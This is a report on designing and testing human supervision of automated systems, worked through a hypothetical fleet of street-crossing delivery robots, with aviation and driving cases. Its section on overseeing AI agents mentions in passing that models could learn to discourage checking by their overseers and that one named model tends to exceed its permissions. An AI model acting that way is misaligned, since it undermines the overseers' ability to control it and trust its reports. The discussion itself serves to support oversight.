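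The robot's requirement may look sufficient on its own, but it depends on software that recognises glare, and that software can also be wrong. The supervisor may be unable to meet her requirement if the cyclist isn't visible on the video. If so, the company will learn that training can't solve the problem and that it must either add another sensor or forbid crossings in low sun.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) similarly uses STPA with a model of the human operator, for a robot that assists with breast scans. The resulting requirements include confirmation steps, time limits and interface changes, written so that testers can check them.

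### Adapting the method to learned components

A neural network has no written rules for analysts to read, so the fourth step is harder.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace some of the reading with experiments. Their example is a delivery drone that learned to fly through a forest by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good flights. They divide its mission into three phases: flying to the area, avoiding obstacles, and landing. In each phase, they systematically vary the conditions, for example by hiding up to half of the drone's view, delaying its sensor data by up to five frames or adding wind of up to 40 mph. They then look for flights on which the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They use the results either to limit the conditions in which it may fly or to change its training, after which they repeat the tests.

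This suits the grocery robots well, since low sun, rain and video delay are easy to vary on recorded crossings. But five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, and a tester will still miss a hazard that depends on a sixth condition. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give formal guarantees and that people have to interpret the results.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. By their classification, only two covered the system's development as well as its operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, therefore adds developers to the control structure. An engineer who leaves something out of the reward, for example, has taken an unsafe action in the same sense as a driver who doesn't brake. At the grocery company, the engineering team would take an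 unsafe action if it released new software without measuring how often robots call.

DeepSTPA also covers the layers inside the neural network. This seems less useful, because engineers can seldom trace a missed cyclist to one setting in one layer. Qi and colleagues rate their method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but also slower and more complex. They made that comparison themselves, and analysing a more detailed diagram will almost inevitably reveal more problems.

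### The chance that both fail

STPA identifies ways for the robot and the supervisor to fail together but not how often they will. Suppose the software wrongly classifies 1 crossing in 1,000 as clear, and the supervisor misses 1 unsafe crossing in 100, which is better than the company had hoped. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 crossing in 100,000. A fleet of 120 robots that each make 50 crossings a day would start an unsafe crossing about once every 17 days.

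The supervisor's errors and the software's are independent only if she is no more likely to miss a danger when the software has missed it too. In low sun, she is much more likely to. Automation bias also makes her more likely to miss a danger after seeing the software's high score. And if the conditions that cause software errors also produce more calls, she has less time for each.

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make errors. They typically break a task into steps, estimate the chance of an error at each step and adjust it for conditions such as stress. One of the best-known methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from the nuclear industry and accounts for how one error can make another more likely.

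A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *d* be the share of the software's errors whose cause also defeats the supervisor every time, and suppose she misses the usual 1 in 100 of the others. The chance that she misses a given software error is then

d + (1 − d) × 0.01

If *d* is one half, this equals (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 50.5%. The unsafe crossings then come to about 1 in 2,000, some 50 times as many as under independence:

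| Software errors that also defeat the supervisor | Software errors she misses | Unsafe crossings | Per day, for 6,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 20 | 6% | 1 in 17,000 | 0.4 |
| Half | 50.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 3 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 6 |

Under "ask when unsure", the supervisor never sees the machine's confident errors. If all the errors in this example are confident, the error rate stays at 1 in 1,000 however good she is.

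The company can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Suppose half of the errors have a shared cause, and training reduces the supervisor's miss rate for the other half from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This prevents less than one unsafe crossing a month. Reducing the proportion of errors with a shared cause from half to a quarter, perhaps by adding a second sensor, prevents about 45 a month.

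Dependence can also help the company. A cyclist with a trailer confuses the software but is obvious to a person, so the supervisor might catch nearly all errors of that kind. The company can only find out by showing supervisors the software's actual errors and counting how many they miss. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 1 in 100, the company needs them to catch every one of about 300 different errors. At one error per 1,000 crossings, the full fleet would take 50 days to produce that many, and ten trial robots would take 600 days. Before launch, the company will therefore have to stage most of the errors, which means guessing which kinds the software will make.

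### Whether human error has a probability

Leveson and Thomas would object to putting any probability on the supervisor's errors. They argue that failure probabilities apply only to random behaviour, and that people and software don't behave randomly. A supervisor who approves a bad crossing because the score misled her will probably do so again whenever the score misleads her in the same way.

The cause of an error matters more than the number assigned to it, but in a stable job the causes recur often enough for the company to count them. If low sun affects one crossing in 50, and supervisors approve half of the unsafe crossings in low sun, the company can use those figures without assuming that supervisors approve crossings at random.

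The objection is much stronger for a new task. An error rate for trained operators who follow written procedures in a nuclear control room is a poor guide to the error rate of a person who approves a robot's crossing every 20 seconds. Estimates for hardware can go wrong in the same way. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Until the company has measured its own supervisors' error rates, the requirements should list any borrowed probability as an assumption, with a date for testing it.

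Refusing to use numbers also has a drawback. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results of an STPA by the losses they could lead to, but most of the grocery company's scenarios lead to the same loss, a collision in the road. The company can't choose between a second sensor and more supervisors without some estimate of how many collisions each would prevent.

### How far to trust the analysis

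According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that older techniques found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, the analysts had not been told about a real accident, and only STPA found its cause. That is a good test, but Leveson and Thomas are STPA's leading advocates, and they support the claim by citing presentations at MIT's own workshops, without giving figures. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes STPA more modestly, as a complement to traditional techniques. The grocery company still needs an FMEA to cover component failures such as broken cameras.

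A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better. Phillips and colleagues used STPA and France's questions to find out why lorry drivers at a Dutch port ignored signs diverting them from closed terminals. They identified 92 unsafe actions and more than 400 scenarios, for which they designed 29 countermeasures. Their evidence came from documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They had not yet interviewed any drivers, so the reasons they gave for the drivers' behaviour were partly guesses.

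They also found that France's questions overlap, since a person's beliefs largely explain their choices. With a different set of prompts, they came up with further explanations, such as that drivers might go to a closed terminal just to see it for themselves. The prompts therefore affect the results, and the analysts' experience probably does too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the fourth step, partly because new analysts get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

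There is less evidence about supervising small drones, the work most similar to the grocery company's. Only one of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues was about drones. Senczyszyn and colleagues studied the drone's behaviour but not the supervisor's. Cleland-Huang and colleagues consider people who work with several drones, but they offer a framework for designing such systems and don't measure how often the people and drones fail together. Cummings and Mitchell at least measured, in a simulation, how supervision fails when people don't notice that an aircraft needs help.

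The company can roughly estimate how many scenarios its analysis has missed by having two teams analyse the same crossing separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if its 30 scenarios are also half of the total, there are about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate also assumes that the teams miss scenarios independently, and engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Putting an experienced supervisor on one team and someone who cycles to work on the other would help.

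## Design features that keep a system within its limits

Even two careful teams will leave some scenarios off their lists, so the grocery company also needs protection against problems nobody foresaw. For example, a robot can stay at the kerb whenever its sensors can't detect the road, whatever the cause. Engineers can build this protection into the machine or into the supervisor's job, and each feature can fail in a different way.

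### Noticing that conditions have changed

A domain monitor checks whether a running system is still inside its operational design domain. On a grocery robot, it would read the light level, the rain sensor, the road width on the map and the delay on the mobile link, and compare each with its limit. As a value nears its limit, the monitor restricts what the robot may do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which monitors reduce a vehicle's functions before its performance becomes unsafe.

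For a car, the obvious restriction is a lower speed, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down would be a mistake for a robot crossing a road, because at 0.7 metres per second instead of 1.4, it would spend more than 11 seconds on an eight-metre road instead of about six. In poor light, the robot should keep its speed and give up a function, such as crossing away from pedestrian signals.

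According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), an automated lorry that leaves its domain must classify each condition correctly, recognise that it is outside the domain, and then carry out a safe manoeuvre. If each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work about 97% of the time.

If the monitor fails to detect that the vehicle has left its operating limits, the vehicle may drive on normally until something goes wrong. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that whether the vehicle can still bring itself to a safe stop could then be a matter of luck. The person in charge also gets no warning. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* distinguishes a system limit, at which the car asks the driver to take over, from a system failure, in which the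 display still shows the automation as active while the car responds wrongly. A takeover request therefore protects people only when the car can detect the limit.

The limits of a learned component are harder to monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions, so the written limits may not match the range of the training data. A dry road in good light may meet every written limit and still confuse the robot if fallen leaves hide the kerb. A second monitor can compare each image with the training data and flag unfamiliar ones. It will also flag some unfamiliar but harmless images and, like the software's confidence score, may miss low sun.

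A monitor can also switch back and forth when conditions hover around a limit. If the limit is 1,000 lux and clouds are passing at dusk, the robot might gain and lose permission to cross several times a minute. The company can prevent this by withdrawing permission when the light falls below 1,000 lux and restoring it only after the light has stayed above 1,200 lux for five minutes.

### A fallback that can wait for a person

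*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) distinguishes between a minimal risk condition, a state in which the vehicle poses less danger, and the minimal risk manoeuvre that gets it there. For example, being parked on the hard shoulder is a minimal risk condition, and pulling over is the manoeuvre. Research cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. A car that brakes immediately in its lane may be hit from behind, while one that continues to a lay-by must drive further with the fault.

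The loss of the regular signal from the office has to trigger the fallback, because a robot that has lost its connection can't receive a command to stop. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that remote driving depends so heavily on the network that the area where it works can split into separate islands. A robot that might need a supervisor to steer it out of the road shouldn't start crossing in a gap between these islands.

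The fallback also has to stay safe for as long as people may take to respond. When seven grocery robots call at once, the last may wait 240 seconds, so each robot has to get to a kerb first and have enough battery for the wait. Stops that are safe one at a time can cause trouble when they happen together, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

### A simple controller that takes over in time

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted three times over the radio, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

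*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A monitor watches the system and, when necessary, replaces the main controller's command with one from a simple backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. The main controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. Engineers don't have to verify the backup again when they change the main controller, which would suit a company that releases new software every two weeks.

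The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the system can still avoid a collision. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple switching rule in which the monitor predicts where the main controller's command will put the system one time step later. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

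For a vehicle approaching something it must not reach, a state is safe if

distance ≥ speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a robot rolls towards the kerb at 1.4 metres per second and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.98 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the robot travels 0.14 metres between checks:

| Distance to the kerb now | Distance after one more step | Result |
|---|---|---|
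| 1.30 m | 1.16 m | The main controller continues |
| 1.16 m | 1.02 m | The main controller continues |
| 1.02 m | 0.88 m | The backup brakes |

The robot stops four centimetres from the edge. In practice, the company would add a margin for wet paving and slow brakes.

Once the robot is on the road, stopping no longer makes it safe, and the backup has to get it to one kerb or the other. Suppose the road is eight metres wide and the robot needs one second to reverse direction. Its worst position is about 3.3 metres from the start, where reaching either kerb takes 3.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 47 metres in that time, so the robot needs to see at least that far. If it could only go forwards, it would need to see about 80 metres. At dusk, however, the camera detects cyclists at only 40 metres, which is too short in either case.

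There are several ways to derive a switching rule. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. A formula worked out in advance is quick to check but may make the backup intervene unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system can instead simulate the recovery during operation. This handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

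People may switch off a system that intervenes unnecessarily. The designers of the F-16 system therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and it could not prevent collisions while off. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began with 1.5 seconds or more to spare.

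The backup protects the robot from bad driving, but the guarantee also depends on what the monitor can detect. If the robot's camera misses a cyclist, the predicted state looks safe and the backup doesn't act. This is another reason to add a second sensor that glare doesn't affect.

### Watching the person

An attention monitor can time each look away from the road separately, as Ford's did, or add up the time over a sliding window, as Euro NCAP now asks. If a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for one second, a rule that requires five unbroken seconds of looking away never triggers an alert. Euro NCAP's limit, a total of ten seconds in any 30, triggers one after 16 seconds.

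Drivers need reminders to watch the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites research in which people using driver assistance without attention reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time, although they were still responsible for supervising the car. In a simulator study it also cites, people looked at the road ahead 74.5% of the time when driving by hand, but only 54% of the time during automated driving, when they were free to do other things.

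But distraction is hard to detect. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a test of four algorithms that combined drivers' glances with data such as speed and steering. The algorithms identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when there was no distraction, and one algorithm's accuracy fell to 30% under heavy distraction. These results don't show how well the monitors in today's cars work, or whether adding up glances prevents crashes. A driver can also watch the road while thinking about something else.

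Even a much better monitor could produce mostly false alerts, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a driver is distracted in 20 of every 1,000 half-minute periods, and the monitor flags 90% of those but also 5% of the others. It would give 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, and drivers may well start to ignore it. According to *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, drivers' acceptance of warnings is often low and depends partly on how reliable and useful they think the automation is.

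Staged alerts deal with this by starting gently and becoming more urgent. A light might come on first, followed by a sound and then a vibrating seat. The last stage has to work without the person, as it did in the F-16. *Adaptive automation* describes two opposite responses to a distracted driver. The car can let people drive and take over when they look away, or it can do the driving and make them take the wheel when they stop watching. According to *Adaptive automation*, the car industry has roughly followed the second approach. This may deter people from looking away, but it hands the car to someone who has just shown that they aren't watching the road.

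Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose adjusting the automation continuously to what the driver and the car can each contribute. They score two deficits from 0 to 1, one for the driver and one for the car, and combine them:

cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

If the driver's deficit is 0.6 and the car's is 0.5, the result is 0.1. A positive result means that the two can't do the whole job together, so the car should act as the figure approaches zero, for example by making a safety stop. The proposal is untested, and Halin and colleagues say that nobody has yet established how to estimate the inputs reliably. The calculation also assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly. With deficits of 0.4 each, the result is −0.2, which would suggest that they can do the whole job even if both are bad at noticing the same stopped vehicle.

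### Displays and workload caps

A supervisor can prevent a bad action only if the screen shows it in advance. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest showing a drone's progress, its next planned actions and an estimate of how reliable its decisions are in the current situation. The grocery robot's screen could show "crossing in 2 seconds" and shade the road behind a parked van. The shading is useful because the supervisor can check it at a glance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided.

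Showing the software's confidence score can mislead people when the score is high but the software is wrong. The company could show the score only after the supervisor has decided, and ask the supervisor to look again if the score and the decision disagree. This would take more time, so the company would have to measure the interaction time again before deciding how many robots to assign to each supervisor.

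A workload cap protects that time. The dispatch software counts the robots assigned to each supervisor and assigns no more once the count reaches the limit. For "ask when unsure", the earlier fan-out calculation gives a limit of seven. But seven robots on a quiet estate are much less work than seven beside roadworks, so the software should also track how long calls are waiting. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest changing the type and frequency of alerts when a person's responses slow. That could help an overloaded supervisor, but fewer alerts might also hide the problem causing the overload.

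### Keeping people able to oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the needs of people who oversee AI agents as being as important as the agents' abilities. Only one of the six main measures here has direct support from the trials discussed below:

| Measure | How it works | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Own view first | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Trials of this and similar measures, with mixed results |
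| Gated actions | The agent can't take a consequential step until someone explicitly verifies it | Proposal |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together | Proposal |
| Planted errors | The organisation inserts known mistakes and checks whether the overseer catches them | Proposal |
| Rotation | Overseers move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it | Proposal that draws on older automation research |
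| Practice without AI | Overseers regularly do the underlying work themselves | Proposal that draws on research into skill loss |

Gating and batch review work best together. An agent that edits 30 files can show all the edits at once, because the overseer can still undo them. It should stop and ask for approval before it deletes a customer database. Asking for approval of every small edit would risk causing approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, which would leave fewer requests for people to review.

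Planted errors show when an overseer's attention has slipped, but they don't improve it by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers who know someone is timing them may simply leave each request open for longer.

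They also recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the agent's output. A programmer with a deadline has a strong reason to click "approve", however good the interface is.

### Does it help to think first?

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several with 199 people online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

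When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the forcing groups followed wrong advice 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a confidence figure to the explanation when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference.

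Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Still, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings might therefore pick one that makes people worse at catching errors.

Newer trials are inconclusive. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group overlooked significantly fewer errors than the "what if"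 group, but not significantly fewer than the control group.

The adjusted analysis in the same paper conflicts with the raw results. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate answer were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as in the control group. But the four groups are in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and the tasks with and without errors also change places. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round in the model, in which case the questions helped. Until someone checks, the trial is poor evidence of whether the questions help or harm accuracy.

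*AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in a more serious setting, where three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. The grocery company could try asking supervisors for their own judgement first, but it should test this on its own crossings.

### Three objections to supporting overseers

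One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' proposals is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will shrink as they get used to agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while following a multi-step plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The difference between the tools is real, but part of their evidence for harm is people's own reports of losing concentration, which can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

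Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, since some of their measures are tools. But an explanation helps only someone who still has the attention and knowledge to check it, and it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. No screen design will keep a person alert indefinitely. Their argument seems right, and it is a good reason to include working hours in the requirements.

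Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to do what people want. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that failures will still occur when flexible agents serve people with conflicting needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop: developers train models partly on people's approval, and tired people approve fluent, confident answers too easily, so models could learn to produce answers that discourage checking. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it. Their first point is stronger for now, because GPT-6.1 Astra tends to exceed its permissions.

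### Five requirements for the robots

The grocery company could turn these features into five requirements for "ask when unsure". The figures are illustrative.

1. When the light, rain, road width or traffic speed is outside the approved range, the system shall block new crossings within 0.5 seconds.
2. When a robot at a kerb calls for help, the system shall move it clear of the dropped kerb within 10 seconds and keep it safe there for at least 240 seconds without an answer.
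3. When one more step would leave a robot unable to get off the road before a detected vehicle arrives, the system shall give control to the backup within 0.1 seconds.
4. When a supervisor already has seven robots, the system shall reject any further robot within one second.
5. When a supervisor has approved two of the last ten planted unsafe crossings, the system shall pass that supervisor's robots to colleagues, or hold them at a kerb, within five minutes.

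The requirements affect one another. Colleagues who already have seven robots can't take any more, so the fifth requirement has to let some robots wait. The supervisor looks at the last robot's video after 240 seconds and takes another 40 seconds to answer, so the company should test waits of at least 280 seconds and make sure that a robot never crosses just because nobody has replied.

The planted crossings in the fifth requirement are recordings, so approving one doesn't move a robot. A supervisor who misses 5% of unsafe crossings, as the company's target allows, has about a 9% chance of missing at least two in ten, compared with 85% for one who misses 30%. If the company plants one every half hour, ten take five hours, which is too slow to catch someone who is tired today. Planting them more often would give a faster result but, as with other staged faults, would keep supervisors unusually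 alert.

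## Testing people and machines together, before and after release

Several of the grocery company's requirements work only if supervisors respond as the engineers expect. Boeing made similar assumptions about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. Its new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing thought pilots would do if MCAS activated when it shouldn't.

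Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this with pilots in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing then rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

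In both fatal accidents, a false reading of the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air triggered MCAS. The same false reading made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's tests included none of these alerts, because the engineers moved the stabiliser directly without simulating a false reading.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the nose was already too low and the controls stayed heavy. They seem to have switched the trim back on shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

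A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. But even that crew switched off the electric trim only after several automatic nose-down inputs, and briefly switched it back on before leaving it off. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the accident crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would" (AINonline, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

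The NTSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for displays that show a crew what to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

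A fuller simulation would have shown Boeing how pilots coped with all the alerts at once. It still might not have predicted the accidents, because pilots who come to a simulator to assess a fault expect one.

The grocery company should therefore test each assumption about its supervisors separately, and start each test from the cause of the problem. A power cut, for example, darkens the street, makes many robots call at once and may slow the mobile network. If the company tests supervisors on dark video one day and a long queue the next, it learns little about how they would cope with both at once in a power cut.

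### Making the test realistic

Test participants should resemble the people who will do the job. An engineer who wrote the crossing software knows that the confidence score can stay high in glare, but a supervisor hired last month may not.

Tests should also cover the drivers and cyclists who meet the robots. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that researchers often test an automated car's software against simulated drivers, commonly using simple models that misrepresent how people drive. For their own study, they had people merge with an automated car in a driving simulator and used merges between two human drivers as the baseline. They measured how safe drivers felt, how they rated the other car's behaviour, how hard they had to work and whether the merge succeeded. The grocery company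 could similarly compare how drivers react to a robot at the kerb and to a pedestrian, because a robot's supervisor may never find out that drivers are braking sharply when the robot hesitates.

The automation in the test should perform as badly as the requirements allow. If they permit a half-second video delay and four robots per supervisor, the test should include both at the same time.

Surprise is the hardest condition to reproduce because a supervisor who has been through one staged failure expects another. Each person can therefore give only one surprised response to each kind of failure. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten supervisors respond correctly the first time, the company needs to test 29 people and have all of them respond correctly. Its business plan includes only ten supervisors, so it would have to recruit people just for the test.

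### Raising the difficulty

In joint activity testing, researchers measure how well people and a machine perform together as the task gets harder. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say it aims to anticipate how the combination will respond to situations that nobody tested. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that tests of individual components can miss brittleness, a collapse of performance in critical situations. By 2021 the researchers had tried the method in four domains, according to *Joint Activity Testing*, a notice from their laboratory, CSEL.

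Suppose the grocery company compares two screens for "confirm every crossing". Screen A shows the software's score beside the video. Screen B hides the score until the supervisor has decided. The company counts how many of 100 unsafe crossings the robot and supervisor together prevent, with these invented results:

| Conditions | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| One robot waiting, dry daylight | 99 | 96 |
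| Two robots waiting, dusk | 98 | 95 |
| Three robots waiting, rain, delayed video | 90 | 92 |
| Four robots waiting, low sun, a high score that is wrong | 45 | 84 |

If 70% of unsafe crossings in summer happen in the first set of conditions, 20% in the second, 8% in the third and 2% in the last, screen A prevents 97% of them and screen B 95%. If the shares in winter are 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, screen A prevents 89% and screen B 93%. A company that tested only in summer would therefore choose the worse screen for winter.

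Results like these are less reliable for predicting performance in conditions harder than those in the last row, because a brittle system can perform steadily until just before it collapses. Screen A lost only one point between the first row and the second. What counts as harder is also a matter of judgement. The cyclist with a trailer is hard only for the software, so the company should separately vary what is hard for the robot and what is hard for the supervisor.

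### Waiting for rare errors

If the company wants to show with 95% confidence that a supervisor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's errors, the formula for error-free trials gives 299 errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 crossings, the supervisor has to check about 299,000 crossings. With 20 seconds for each check, this takes

299,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1,660 hours

or about 42 forty-hour weeks. Ten supervisors could share the work and finish in about a month, but the result would then describe the group and could hide one careless member. Even a supervisor who misses only 1 error in 200 has just a 22% chance of passing. The company's actual target, no more than 5 misses in 100, needs only 59 errors, but even that takes about 330 hours.

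Planting errors saves most of this time. The company mixes recordings of unsafe crossings into the supervisor's ordinary requests:

| Share of requests that are unsafe | Time to see 299 of them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as in normal service | 1,660 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 166 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 33 hours |

However, people miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer, which psychologists who study visual search call the prevalence effect. In the fastest test, someone sees an unsafe crossing every seven minutes and expects the next one. In normal service, a supervisor who checks crossings without a break sees one about every five and a half hours.

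A test with many planted errors is therefore better for rejecting a design than for approving it. If supervisors miss too many when the error rate is 1 in 20, they will almost certainly miss too many at 1 in 1,000, and the company will have found this out in less than a week. If they pass, the company still doesn't know how they will do when errors are rare, but it could repeat the test at several rates to see how the results change. If supervisors missed 1% of errors at 1 in 20, 2% at 1 in 100 and 4% at 1 in 500, the company should expect them to miss more than 4% in normal service.

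The company could also keep planting errors after the launch at a rate of 1 in 100. Unsafe requests would then be about as common at work as in the test, so the test result would apply to the job. This would take about 1% of supervisors' time. But it works only if supervisors can't recognise the planted crossings. If a video showed leaves on the trees during a December shift, for example, they could tell it was planted.

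### What people do and how it feels

Testers often ask people whether they felt in control, but the answers may not match how people behaved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a driving simulator. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for what those systems do.

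The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a rural road for about 100 seconds at a time. Cruise control held the car at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. They had to overtake slower cars and motorcyclists despite oncoming traffic. Each participant did one run by hand, then eight with automation. In four of these eight, the driver and the automation steered together, and the driver felt the automation's force through the wheel. In the other four, the automation released the wheel when the driver turned it with enough force, and gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped doing so for more than a second.

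In all eight automated runs, the automation behaved as though it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car, among other things.

Drivers responded about 1.3 standard deviations sooner when they steered together with the automation, and their margin before a collision was about a third of a standard deviation larger. The difference in response time may come partly from the measurement, because the researchers detected the start of a response differently in the two modes. Drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed against each other more.

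George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, but confirmed only this last one. They had expected slower responses to go with a weaker feeling of control, but found the opposite. They suggest that a driver who responds late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The car's automation followed a path recorded in advance and so couldn't understand drivers, whose ratings of its understanding probably reflected how the wheel felt.

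This gives the grocery company a reason to count missed cyclists as well as ask supervisors how they feel. But the study is a weak test of how people handle unexpected failures, because the automation failed in every automated run and the researchers had told participants that it might. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary, partly because all 24 participants were young adults from one university's community.

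### Is the system ready for its users?

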